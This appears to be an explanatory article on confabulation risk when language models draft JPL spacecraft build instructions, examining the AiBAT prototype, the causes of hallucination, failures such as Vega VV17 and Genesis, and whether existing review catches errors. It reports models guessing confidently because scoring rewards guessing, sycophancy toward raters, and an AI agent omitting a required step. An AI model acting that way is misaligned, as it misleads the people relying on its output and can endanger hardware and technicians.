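# Confabulation risk when language models write spacecraft build instructions

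## Spacecraft build instructions and language-model confabulation

A build instruction is a document that technicians follow step by step to assemble, test or maintain hardware, and where they record what they did. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds robotic spacecraft such as the Mars rovers, calls its version an IBAT, short for Instructions for Build, Assembly, and Test. Engineers write these documents by hand, and much of the work is copying facts from drawings and parts lists. Large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, seem an obvious way to help with this, and JPL engineers have built a prototype, AiBAT, that uses one to draft part of the instruction.

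Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, a problem popularly called hallucination and more technically confabulation. In a build instruction, a false statement can damage flight hardware or injure the person following it. One view is that existing expert review and quality checks can contain the risk. Another is that the model should use only facts from approved engineering documents. A more sceptical view is that nobody has yet shown that signatures on a document are a strong enough safeguard. Judging between these views requires knowing how build instructions are produced and why models make errors.

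### What the document is for

*AiBAT* (Nuernberger, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the JPL paper on the prototype, lists three functions of an IBAT. Engineers use it to plan the operations on a piece of hardware, the people who carry out those operations follow it, and it then serves as the record of what they did. JPL uses IBATs for electronic and mechanical fabrication, environmental testing and any other operation on hardware. Because the same document is both the instructions and the record, a wrong value in it reaches the people doing the work and also stays in the file that engineers consult later, when a unit malfunctions and they want to know which adhesive is under which part.

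A build instruction explains how to make the assembly that a drawing specifies. In 2015 Tech Briefs described the web application in which JPL staff write and complete these instructions. The application holds a list of parts and tools, the steps of the build, and information about a particular part that neither a drawing nor a test procedure can capture. An instruction's content therefore comes partly from the engineering record (the approved drawings, parts lists, specifications and design models) and partly from engineers who know the process.

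### One instruction, from drawing to build book

Nuernberger and colleagues include a sample of a small job, gluing two temperature sensors to a circuit board. A numbered note on the assembly drawing specifies that the builder should bond sensors PRT1 and PRT2 to item 1, the board, with item 5, a thermally conductive material. The drawing has authority because the organisations involved have signed it off.

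The author then turns the note into a step. At JPL the author is a subject-matter expert, an engineer who knows the hardware and process well enough to judge whether an instruction is right. In the electronic fabrication division, the author can start from a template with blanks. The finished step cites the drawing and note number and names the two sensors and item 5. It also adds details that the drawing note leaves out: the white ceramic side goes down, the serial number stays visible, the label stays on, and if a sensor has no serial number, the technician stamps one on in ink. Other steps need an adhesive's cure time or a table of reference designators, the short codes such as U4 that identify each component on a board.

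Colleagues in the author's organisation review the draft, as does quality assurance (QA), a separate organisation that also verifies that technicians did the work as required. QA is separate because NASA Policy Directive 8730.5B calls for independent assurance that work complies with its requirements. JPL's application collects electronic signatures from both engineering and QA, and logs changes.

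A technician then works through the steps, and QA signs some of them. An inspection point is a step at which work must stop until an inspector has witnessed or verified it. For the sensors, a sensible inspection point would be after bonding and before anything covers them, while an inspector can still see which way up they sit. According to a JPL job advertisement, *Electronic Inspector III*, inspectors examine parts on arrival, work in progress and finished assemblies; measure dimensions; check workmanship; and write up nonconformances, which are cases where the hardware fails to meet a requirement. They also review the build book, the accumulated instructions and records for a piece of hardware.

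Work often departs from the plan because a step is missing or a tool does not fit, and someone has to change an instruction that has already been signed. Engineers call such a marked change a redline, after the red pen traditionally used on printed copies. Some aerospace companies still marked up paper this way in 2014, according to Silva-Martinez's *Cognitive Functions used in Redlined Procedures*. First Resonance's *Redlines and deviations* documents a commercial manufacturing system in which a redline changes the procedure for one run only, and the master procedure stays the same until someone adds the correction to it. JPL's rules may differ in detail. But wherever nobody corrects the master procedure, the next author can copy the mistake, and so can a model that learns from old instructions. Nuernberger and colleagues note that redlined and reworked IBATs reduce the supply of good examples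 to give a model.

By the end, the instruction with its signatures, redlines and inspection results has become the record of the build.

JPL produces around 7,000 build instructions a year, or about 28 every working day. Nuernberger and colleagues estimate that each electronic fabrication instruction for Europa Clipper, NASA's probe to Jupiter's moon Europa, took 10 to 20 hours to draft. The mission had over 6,000 instructions. If all of JPL's instructions took that long, drafting them would take 70,000 to 140,000 hours a year, though an estimate from one division may not hold for the others. The volume matters for safety as well as cost, because a serious error in one instruction out of a hundred would mean 70 faulty instructions a year for reviewers to find.

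### The word "confabulation"

The term "confabulation" comes from neurology and psychiatry, where it describes how patients with memory disorders fill gaps in memory with invented recollections, without intending to deceive. The comparison with language models is only that they also fill gaps fluently. It implies nothing about what, if anything, goes on inside them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the word in its guidance on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which defines confabulation as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. A footnote records the objection that the popular alternatives, "hallucination" and "fabrication", attribute human characteristics to software. NIST also counts output that diverges from the input or contradicts what the model wrote earlier in the same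 context. This is important for build instructions because it includes cases where a model has the right drawing in its input but writes down a different part number, even though no information was missing.

Some researchers use "confabulation" more narrowly. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it only for answers that a model produces without enough knowledge to support them, which are arbitrary and can change from one run to the next. Asking the same question several times and comparing the answers can reveal this kind of confabulation. But a part number that is wrong in the same way every time is no safer, so the broad sense, false but plausible content from a language model, suits this subject better.

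### Why a language model confabulates

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust a model until it gives high probability to the kind of text found in its training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this alone leads to false statements, even if the training data contain none. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

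Their argument compares writing with sorting. Suppose someone mixes valid statements from the training text with an equal number of randomly chosen false ones, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can do the sorting, after a fashion: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some cut-off. If the model sorts badly, it must also write badly. In symbols,

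e ≥ 2m − v/w − δ

Here e is the share of the model's output that is false, m is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, and v and w are the numbers of plausible statements that are valid and wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above a cut-off of 1/w and the total the training text gives them. For birthdays v/w is small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and pretraining tends to push δ towards zero, so the error rate e is at least about twice the sorting error m.

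The size of the sorting error depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns, so a model learns to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones and rarely misspells. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues show that for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, the error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models seldom get them wrong.

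A build instruction contains both recurring wording and arbitrary facts. The wording of a soldering step recurs across thousands of documents, since JPL projects are very different but, as Nuernberger and colleagues observe, their low-level tasks stay similar. The material that holds PRT1 to one particular board is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday. JPL's drawings are also proprietary, and export controls cover most of the data the team worked with, so that fact is probably not in a commercial model's training data. The model is therefore likely to write a step that follows the house style perfectly but names the wrong material, and a reviewer could not detect the error from the prose.

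The natural remedy is to put the drawing's text into the model's input and restrict the output to facts found there, which is called grounding. The model then doesn't have to recall a fact, but it may still copy it incorrectly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3", even though the word was in the question. Models receive text in chunks, in this case D/EEP/SEE/K, and do not handle single letters directly. DeepSeek's reasoning model, which spelled the word out first, counted correctly. Single characters also matter in part numbers and reference designators, where one character can distinguish two different parts.

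After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to remove false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that confabulation survives this training because of how models are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns an average of 0.3 points by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing always gives the higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two models on a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, but its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often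 and made far fewer errors. Developers use such scores to choose their data and methods.

Training on human ratings may add to the problem because raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). If an engineer's request contains a wrong assumption, the model could return a draft based on that assumption.

Researchers disagree about whether confabulation is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that it would be easy to make a model that does, by giving it a database of answers and a calculator and having it output "I don't know" to everything else. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, also says that models can avoid the error by abstaining. The disagreement seems to be about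 definitions, since Xu and colleagues count any departure from the true answer as a hallucination, while Kalai and colleagues don't count an abstention as an error. The second definition is the useful one for a build instruction, because a flagged blank takes an engineer a few minutes to deal with.

To get a model to leave a blank when it is unsure, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9 the penalty is nine points, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 9, or −6. In the *Nature* study, Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of three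 and nine points they all scored worse than a model that never answered.

Small models did worse still. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, about the size of the one JPL used in its prototype. With the confidence threshold at 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. These were trivia questions, and newer or larger models may do better. Still, an engineer who tells a drafting model to leave blank anything it is less than 90% certain of should not assume that it will leave the right items blank.

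### Four ways for a draft to be wrong

The sensor job can go wrong in four ways that call for different checks.

| Error | Example in the draft |
|---|---|
| Invented content | A cure of 24 hours at 60 °C, when no approved document gives a time or temperature |
| Miscopied content | "Bond PRT1 and PRT3", when the drawing note has PRT1 and PRT2 |
| Content in the wrong place | Item 5, the right material for the sensors, in the step that bonds a connector |
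| Omission | No warning to leave the sensor's label on |

Invented, miscopied and misplaced content are all confabulation in NIST's sense. An omission is a required step, value or warning that is missing from the draft. Omissions should be considered alongside confabulation because the same model produces them and the same reviewer has to find them. However, a search for false statements will not find an omission, since every statement in the draft may be true.

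Software can catch some of these errors with deterministic checks, which are fixed rules that always give the same result for the same input. One such check compares every reference designator in the draft with the parts list. If the board has no PRT3, the check will flag the miscopied step. It will miss the misplaced adhesive, because item 5 is on the list. A deterministic check can catch a missing warning only if someone has written down which warnings each kind of step requires.

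Nuernberger and colleagues graded omitted or unnecessary information as a minor error and wrong or misplaced information as a major one. Treating omissions as minor is reasonable for a missing cross-reference but much less so for a missing safety warning.

An error that passes every check and reaches the hardware is called an escape. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants, makes escapes more likely. NIST warns that as these systems become more reliable, people may come to over-rely on them, so an engineer who has read fifty clean drafts may well read the next one faster.

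## How a false instruction can damage hardware or injure people

An error that escapes every check causes harm only when someone acts on it and the hardware reaches a situation where the error matters. That can take a second or several years. Nuernberger and colleagues write that authoring errors are unlikely today, but that the consequences can be severe because spacecraft hardware is so sensitive. They don't work through an example, but their sample step for bonding temperature sensors can serve as one.

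### Three errors in one bonding step

The errors below are illustrative. AiBAT did not make them, and JPL may have checks that would catch them sooner. In the correct step, the thermally conductive material (item 5) holds PRT1 and PRT2 to the board. These are platinum resistance thermometers (PRTs), sensors whose electrical resistance changes with temperature.

Suppose the draft has item 7 instead of item 5, a plausible slip because another sample note in the JPL paper specifies an item 7 for bonding a different part. If the board's parts list includes an item 7, a rule that only looks up item numbers will pass the step. The sensor measures its own temperature, which follows the board's only if heat flows easily through the adhesive, so an adhesive that conducts heat poorly makes the readings lag or sit a few degrees off. The wrong adhesive can also cause mechanical damage, and NASA's workmanship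 guidance rules out flexible materials that expand a lot with heat where the stress could be damaging. A silicone adhesive can also contaminate other hardware, so NASA's standard for adhesives and coatings on electronic assemblies, NASA-STD-8739.1B, requires separate ovens, tools and garments for silicone work.

A reviewer with the drawing open could notice the wrong item number, since the standard requires the manufacturing documents to name the bonding material. The technician or the inspector could notice it too, since JPL trains both operators and inspection personnel in this standard, according to its *Course Catalog*. After the work, an inspector can check the mix record, which lists the materials, mix ratio, time and operator for each batch of adhesive. But the record will match the false instruction, because the technician followed it, so the inspector has to compare the record with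 the drawing. The next good chance to catch the error is a thermal test in which PRT1's readings differ from those of nearby sensors and an engineer asks why.

A draft could also get the material right but leave out the serial-number note, which tells the technician to ink-stamp the number on a sensor if only the packaging has it. The sensors would still work, but if the technician throws the packaging away, nobody can tell which sensor is PRT1. That matters if each sensor has its own calibration or if the manufacturer later reports a bad production lot. An experienced technician would probably see the number on the packaging and wonder where to put it. An inspector would notice the missing number if the record had a field for it, but a draft that omits the note might omit the field too.

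A drafting system could also easily omit the cure, the reaction that hardens the adhesive. The sensor step printed in the paper has no line for curing. In the paper's example for underfill, the material that fills the gap beneath a chip, the curing details are in a separate substep after the description of the action and the table of components. If a drafting system handled the sensor bond similarly and dropped that substep, the rest would still look complete. A trained technician knows that adhesive has to cure and may look up the manufacturer's schedule, but the instruction would still be wrong for the next board. An inspector could also catch the omission, because NASA's standard requires full cure before visual inspection, except for inspections meant to happen earlier.

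The standard also requires a hardness test on a sample from each batch of adhesive. The test shows that the technician mixed the batch correctly, but the standard allows the sample to cure for a different time than the flight hardware. The sample can pass while the adhesive under PRT1 is still soft.

The cost of repair depends on when someone notices:

| Error | In draft review | At inspection after bonding | In spacecraft testing | After launch |
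|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 7 for item 5 | Author corrects one digit | Technician removes the sensor, cleans the board and bonds a new sensor | Team also opens the unit and repeats tests | Engineers adjust the readings, if they can estimate the offset |
| No serial-number note | Author restores the line | Technician stamps the sensor, if someone still knows which bag it came from | Team replaces working sensors or accepts a gap in the record | The gap stays |
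| No cure | Author adds the substep | Technician cures the board | Team may have to rebond the sensor, because newer parts may not tolerate the oven | If the sensor comes loose, the mission loses its readings |

*Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) gives rough estimates of how the cost of correcting an error grows in projects such as large spacecraft and military aircraft. If correcting a mistaken requirement costs 1 unit when the team is still writing requirements, it costs 7 to 16 units during manufacture, 21 to 78 during integration and test, and 29 to more than 1,500 in operation. If we compare the low estimates with each other and the high ones with each other, the correction costs three to five times as much during integration and test as during manufacture, and four to more than ninety times as much in operation.

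These ratios may be too high for a build instruction, since a wrong requirement can spread through a whole design, while a wrong adhesive may affect one board. Shape of Code's *increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021), a blog post on software data, also dismisses claims of orders-of-magnitude increases as hand waving. In one project with 7,000 reported defects, the time to fix a mistake grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases before its discovery, so a mistake found after four phases took only about twice as long to fix as one found after one. Hardware mistakes probably do become expensive to fix faster than software mistakes, because someone has to take the hardware apart, but the square-root result is a good reason not to assume a factor of a hundred.

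### Immediate, latent and irreversible harm

Some errors are obvious immediately. If an instruction gives too high a voltage for a test, the component may burn out while the technician watches, and the team at least knows it has a problem. Other errors, such as specifying the poorly conducting adhesive, cause latent defects, which pass inspection and appear later, perhaps only in the vibration of launch or the vacuum and temperature swings of space.

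Engineers can sometimes fix a latent defect. *Lost in Translation* (Young and Novack, 2017), a NASA presentation on testing, lists known cases in which space hardware pointed, turned or responded in the wrong direction. The sun sensors were cross-wired on TOMS-EP, launched in 1996, and 90 degrees off on TIMED, launched in 2001. Engineers fixed both satellites in software after launch. TERRIERS, a satellite with a reversed command to the electromagnets that turned it, was lost in 1999. A software fix requires a spacecraft that still responds and enough time for the ground team to work out what is wrong.

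Throwing away a labelled bag is a trivial step, but it is as irreversible as drilling a hole or firing an explosive bolt. An inspection point therefore makes sense just before a step that nobody can undo, even if the step looks minor.

### When the technician is at risk

Nuernberger and colleagues tested AiBAT only on electronic fabrication, where a false instruction mostly risks damaging the circuit board. Some other build instructions at JPL cover work that can kill people.

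In lifting instructions, the dangerous errors are a wrong load rating or a missing check on the attachments. The weather satellite NOAA N-Prime fell to a factory floor in 2003 after a crew failed to check that the bolts holding it were in place, and anyone standing underneath would have been crushed. In pressure work, a draft that has "bar" where the specification has "psi" calls for more than fourteen times the intended pressure, because one bar is about 14.5 pounds per square inch. Putting steps in the wrong order is also dangerous, because a fitting that is safe to loosen after venting can fly off under pressure if it is loosened before.

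High-voltage equipment can hold a charge after someone switches it off, so an instruction that omits the step of discharging and measuring it may lead a technician to touch a live part. NASA's adhesives standard defines high voltage as voltage that can start an electrical discharge in the surrounding gas at its pressure, so a level that is harmless in a workshop may arc in thin air and damage the hardware. The documents for encasing an assembly in resin must state whether it counts as high voltage, and if a draft omits this, technicians are left to assume it does not.

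Propellant work leaves the least room for error. Hydrazine, a common spacecraft fuel, is toxic and flammable, so an instruction that omits a leak check or specifies the wrong protective suit can injure someone within moments.

Training and site safety rules also protect people in this kind of work, and an experienced crew may refuse to follow a bad step. A sign-off on finished work gives real protection against a wrong adhesive but almost none against injury, because the inspector arrives after the harm is done. Reviewers therefore have to find the false step before anyone starts.

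### Vega VV17: a misleading procedure

People have made errors of this kind without software. In November 2020 a European Vega rocket lost control about eight minutes after liftoff, when its upper stage ignited. The failure destroyed the two satellites on board, Spain's SEOSAT-Ingenio and France's Taranis.

According to ESA's *Loss of Vega flight VV17* (2020), the control lines to the motors that swivel the engine nozzle were routed and connected incorrectly, so steering commands had the opposite effect. An independent commission traced the error to a misleading integration procedure and found nothing wrong with the qualification of the design. ESA attributed the failure to catch the inversion between assembly and final acceptance to "some inconsistencies between specific requirements and prescribed controls", meaning that the prescribed checks did not fully match what the hardware had to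 do. ESA gave no example, but one possible mismatch would be a test that shows that each motor moves on command but not whether the right one moves in the right direction.

At a press conference covered in Spaceflight Now's *Arianespace targets early 2021 for Vega return-to-flight* (2020), Giovanni Colangelo, ESA's inspector general, said investigators could see the misconnected cables in closeout photos, which are taken during assembly as a record. Quality control engineers had not analysed the photos well enough before launch. Colangelo also described the cable procedure as somewhat open to interpretation.

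The Italian manufacturer, Avio, was responsible for assembling the upper stage, and the launch company, Arianespace, was supposed to review Avio's work. Both had a duty to check, and there was evidence of the error to find. Avio's chief executive, Giulio Ranzo, mentioned the disruption of the pandemic but said it could not justify the failure, because a procedure has to work whoever performs it. He said it had taken 17 flights to find the weakness in this procedure.

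An ambiguous step can produce good hardware for years, as long as the people reading it already know what it means. A drafting model's record may therefore be a poor guide to the quality of its instructions. A model trained on or prompted with ambiguous instructions like this would also have no sign that the wording was bad.

### Genesis: a faithful copy of a wrong design

Vega's cables were installed incorrectly, whereas technicians on NASA's Genesis mission installed parts exactly as an incorrect drawing specified.

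On September 8, 2004, a capsule carrying solar wind particles collected by the Genesis spacecraft hit the Utah desert at 193 miles per hour because its parachutes failed to open. The capsule relied on small sensors called G-switches to start the parachute sequence. In a G-switch, deceleration pushes a mass against a spring until it closes a circuit. Investigators found that the switches had been installed upside down, so the mass could not compress the spring. The explosive charge that should have released the first parachute never fired, so the recovery team had to approach a wreck that still contained it.

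NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report* concluded from the assembly drawing, closeout photographs and recovered units that the switches had been installed as the design drawings showed them, which was upside down. A technician who turned them the right way up would have departed from an approved document, and an inspector comparing the hardware with the drawing would have had every reason to sign off. The capsule would still have crashed if a language model had drafted the instruction and copied every fact from the drawing correctly.

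A planned centrifuge test of the unit could have revealed the error by showing whether the switches responded to deceleration in the right direction, but the project replaced it with an inspection of drawings. An electrical engineer compared the Genesis drawings with those of Stardust, an earlier mission with a similar system, but got the comparison wrong because of inexperience with mechanical drawings. The remaining test on the unit confirmed only that current could flow and did not check orientation.

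Managers had a chance to question the change. Slides at two management reviews had a bullet point ending "separate test not required", but nobody later remembered discussing it. They assumed some other test would establish which way the switches faced. Two more engineers cross-checked an analysis of the parachute requirement without noticing that it contained no verification. Many people also believed the switch circuit was an inherited design that needed less scrutiny, but Young and Novack explain that designers had moved the switches to a different circuit card. NASA's board concluded that technical reviews had become "too superficial and perfunctory".

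As Genesis shows, comparing an instruction with the engineering record can establish only that the author copied the record correctly. Somebody still has to ask what the part is supposed to do. In this case, a functional test would have checked whether the part did it, without depending on anyone's reading of a drawing. The scientists were fortunate, and the board expected them to recover most of the mission's results from the broken capsule.

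### Likelihood times severity

Engineers often estimate risk by multiplying how likely an error is by how bad its consequences would be. A hypothetical error with a 1 in 100 chance of happening and a $1,000 repair bill has an expected cost of $10. Another with a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying a $100 million spacecraft has an expected cost of $1,000. The rarer error deserves more attention, even though a reviewer might never see it in their career. This calculation doesn't work well for injuries, and it makes more sense to set a limit on their likelihood than to average them with repair bills.

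Young and Novack use a similar calculation to argue for testing. They start from a baseline error probability of 1 in 1,000 and adjust it for job conditions. High complexity multiplies it by 5 and good equipment design by 0.5, which gives 2.5 in 1,000. They then show that if an error has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring and a check misses 1 in 100 errors, the chance that an error occurs and goes undetected is 1 in 100,000.

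The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the check misses only 1 in 100 errors. If whatever misled the author also misleads the reviewer, the miss rate for those errors could be far higher. At a miss rate of one half, the chance of an escape is 1 in 2,000, fifty times the calculated chance. A shared error of roughly this kind occurred on Genesis, where successive reviewers all believed that the design was inherited.

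Using a language model changes the likelihood of an error and probably the kind of error, but not its severity, since the wrong adhesive behaves the same way whether a person or a model chose it. Nuernberger and colleagues were describing human authors when they called authoring errors unlikely, so that part of their estimate does not carry over to AiBAT.

### One error in many instructions

Human authors tend to make different mistakes from one another, but a drafting system can put the same mistake in every author's instructions. In JPL's test, all three drawing-and-instruction pairs used the same template, and every worked example in the prompts came from the first pair.

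The prompt for reading drawing notes contains a small example of how this might start. Its list of abbreviations explains PRT as "thermal couple", but NASA's standard defines PRT as a platinum resistance thermometer. If the prompt means a thermocouple, that is a different kind of sensor, which produces a small voltage where two metals meet. The mistake does no damage in the sample step because the finished text never mentions a PRT. But if someone later asked the system to add wiring or test details, every instruction involving a PRT could name the wrong sensor type.

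Suppose 200 instructions a year include the sensor step, and each has a 1% chance of naming the wrong adhesive. If the errors are independent, an average of two instructions a year will be wrong, with an 87% chance of at least one error and almost no chance of ten or more. Now suppose that all 200 authors use the shared template, and the 1% is the chance that the template is wrong. The average is still two a year, but there is a 99% chance that every instruction is right and a 1% chance that all 200 are wrong. Multiplying likelihood by severity for each instruction would give the same figure in both cases, so it would not show that a whole year's boards might need rework.

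Reviewers get 200 chances to spot a shared error, and once someone does, one correction fixes all future drafts. But a reviewer who checks last month's signed instruction for reassurance will find the same wrong material there. Correcting the template also doesn't fix boards that technicians have already built, and the project has to find those one by one. After the Vega failure, the commission recommended extra inspections and tests on the next two rockets because Avio had already built some or all of their hardware.

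### No public case so far

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly attributed damage to a spacecraft to AI-written instructions. An expensive accident reported this year had ordinary causes. *Human Error Caused a $4.1 Million Mishap at NASA's Deep Space Network* (Rabie, 2026) reports that NASA investigators blamed software weaknesses, human error and an undocumented failure for damage to a 70-metre antenna that communicates with distant spacecraft. The investigators also faulted training and procedures. NASA expects repairs to cost $4.1 million to $4.6 million.

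The closest official case comes from drug manufacturing. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is an FDA warning letter to a Michigan company that had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records. The company had not reviewed these documents properly. It had also distributed drugs without the legally required validation of its manufacturing process, and its owner told inspectors that the AI agent had never mentioned the requirement. The FDA recorded this omission but did not link the AI-written documents to any particular injury.

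The lack of a spacecraft case is only weak evidence of safety. AiBAT was a prototype tested on three pairs of documents, so it has had little opportunity to cause damage. Companies that use similar tools may not disclose how they drafted a procedure, and a defect from a recent build might not have appeared yet.

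## The case for AI drafts checked by existing review

The engineers who built AiBAT list confabulation among its main risks, but they argue that JPL's two existing reviews of build instructions could also catch a model's errors. The US drug regulator has since taken a similar position on AI-written manufacturing procedures. If they are right, an unreliable model can still be used for drafting, as long as reviewers reliably catch its errors.

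### The JPL team's argument

Engineers spend hours copying facts from drawings and parts lists when they could be doing work that needs their skill. AiBAT fills in part of the template, and the engineer corrects and completes it.

People also make copying errors when they write build instructions. The JPL team considers these errors rare but potentially severe, so the author's colleagues and QA both review the draft. Reviewers can check a step against the drawing in the same way whether a person or a model wrote it, so JPL could keep both reviews as they are. The team values the potential time savings on drafting at $1.25 million a year and says they could give subject-matter experts more time for review.

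The argument requires fairly little of the model, because a wrong part number in a draft does no harm if someone corrects it. The harm comes from errors that escape review, and their number is the errors in the drafts multiplied by the share that reviewers miss. Suppose, with invented figures, that one human-written instruction in 100 reaches reviewers with a serious error, and that they miss one such error in five. Over JPL's 7,000 instructions a year, 14 errors would escape. If authors who start from an AI draft leave a serious error in three instructions out of 100, reviewers can miss no more than one in 15 if the number of escaped errors is not to rise. The AiBAT paper gives no figures for any of these rates.

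JPL's reviewers may already have practice checking drafts with the kinds of errors AI makes. Tech Briefs reported in 2015 that one aim of JPL's build-instruction software was to let staff find and reuse complete instructions from earlier missions. Users can also bring existing text, images and tables into a new document. An old instruction for a similar board, like an AI draft, can read well but contain the wrong part numbers. The software also validates part information, so some bad part numbers may never reach a reviewer. But an author who reuses an instruction knows to look for errors where the new board differs from the old one, whereas a model can also make mistakes about facts that are the same on both boards.

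The author's job changes more than the team's argument allows for. An engineer who types "item 5" into a step has just read that number on the drawing, but one who finds "item 7" already in the draft has to decide to look it up. JPL would keep both reviews but might lose some of the attention an engineer now gives the drawing before them.

The team also acknowledges that some existing drawing notes and build instructions may be poorly or incorrectly worded, and would prefer not to show those to the model as examples. This supports the point that people make mistakes without AI. But it also weakens the case for relying on existing review, because those instructions have presumably already been through both reviews.

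### How AiBAT drafts a step

In the sensor job, a technician bonds PRT1 and PRT2 to a circuit board with item 5. This example shows what each stage of the system does.

AiBAT starts with an assembly drawing. Custom image-processing code finds the numbered notes and converts them from images to text. The team found this stage very accurate, but had tuned the code to drawings from one division. The prototype did not extract tables, figures or the bill of materials, which the team left for later. It therefore could not use the rest of the drawing to check that item 5 was a thermally conductive adhesive.

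Next, a language model breaks each note into actions, entities and other information. In the sensor note, the action is bonding, and the entities are the two sensors, the board and item 5. The team used Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and included worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting). The team estimates that the prompt for each note is about 7,200 tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads) and the reply about 200. A note is only a sentence or two, so nearly all of the prompt must be instructions and examples.

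The model then writes the step from the parsed notes and a "golden" template, which is the division's standard wording with blanks to fill. The template can supply know-how that the drawing lacks, and the model mainly has to put the right facts in the right blanks.

The software also forces the model's output into a fixed format so that other programs can use it. Such tools usually block, as the model writes, any next token that would break the format. A format can guarantee that a bonding step has an item number in its adhesive field, but not that the number is right. It may even encourage invention, because a model that must fill a field and can't mark it as unknown will put something there.

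AiBAT took an average of 90 seconds to parse each drawing and 40 seconds to write the steps, or about two minutes in total. That compares well with the 10 to 20 hours an engineer needs to produce an electronic fabrication instruction, even if AiBAT produces only part of one.

The prototype ran on JPL's own computers. If a later version used an outside company's model, someone could gain access to the drawings in transit or in that company's storage, which the team lists as another major risk. The team mentions encrypting or sanitising the data as possible remedies. Sanitising would need care, because JPL might want to hide part numbers that the draft has to get right.

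A third risk is a shortage of good data, partly because engineers word the same task in different ways. The team thought this risk was low but planned to look at more documents before deciding.

### The test on three drawings

The test used three assembly drawings from electronic fabrication, each paired with its build instruction. One expert judged the results and graded errors as none, trivial, minor or major. The main measure was the share of notes, or of substeps in the finished instruction, with nothing worse than a trivial error. A note or substep could contain several errors.

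| Drawing and instruction | Notes with no or only trivial errors | Major errors in notes | Substeps with no or only trivial errors | Major errors in substeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 (source of the prompt examples) | 18 of 22 (81.8%) | 1 | 18 of 20 (90.0%) | 0 |
| Pair 2 | 5 of 18 (27.8%) | 13 | 13 of 17 (76.5%) | 2 |
| Pair 3 | 12 of 22 (54.5%) | 6 | 13 of 18 (72.2%) | 3 |

The examples in the prompts came from Pair 1, so Pairs 2 and 3 are a fairer test. In those two pairs, 26 of 35 substeps (74%) passed, and 20 of those 26 had no errors. The nine that failed contained five minor errors and five major ones. The team saw "extremely promising potential" in the substep results, understandably, since more than half of the substeps were ready to use as written, though an author would still have to work out which ones.

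Thirty-five substeps is a small sample. Even if they were independent draws from everything the division writes, the true pass rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 86%. The real uncertainty is larger because the substeps come from only two drawings and so are not independent.

The model did much worse at parsing the notes. Only 17 of the 40 notes in pairs 2 and 3 passed, and the team described the parsing results as mixed overall and poor for pair 2. Most of the major errors in pair 2 were missing actions, information or entities, although the grading scheme generally treated omitted information as a minor error.

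The substep results exclude all of these parsing failures. The team tested step writing separately by giving the model correctly parsed notes, so nobody measured how often the whole system got from a drawing to a correct step. As a rough estimate, if each substep depends on one note and the two stages fail independently, about 21% of substeps would pass for pair 2 (27.8% of 76.5%) and about 39% for pair 3. The true figures could be higher, since a step may not use the part of the note that the model got wrong, or lower, since some steps draw on several notes.

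Combining the stages might change the kind of errors as well as their number. Suppose the parser drops item 5 from the sensor note. The template still has a blank for the adhesive, but the model has no item number to put there. It could leave the blank empty, or it could copy an item number from a similar example in the prompt, which would turn a parsing omission into a false statement in the draft. A test that starts from correctly parsed notes cannot reveal this kind of error.

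The experiment did not test the reviews either, so the claim that existing review can keep confabulation in check is a reasonable expectation but an untested one. The expert who graded the output was there to look for errors and had every reason to expect some, which put them in a different position from a QA reviewer in an ordinary week. The team could have tested its argument directly by putting the ungraded drafts through JPL's normal review and counting how many of the five major errors survived.

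The team leaves open how accurate AiBAT would have to be before JPL used it for real work, and suggests a minimum pass rate as one possibility. A pass rate alone seems a poor choice, because a substep with an unnecessary sentence fails just as one with the wrong adhesive does. A limit on major errors would be better, especially if it counted only those that remain after review.

These results come from a 2024 test of a small 2023 model. The team expected newer models and better-chosen examples to improve them, so the percentages are a poor estimate of what a drafting system can do in late 2026. A more accurate model would also change the reviewer's task, because a draft with one bad substep in a thousand would almost always look finished, while no one would mistake a draft with nine bad substeps in 35 for finished work.

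### AI-planned drives on Mars

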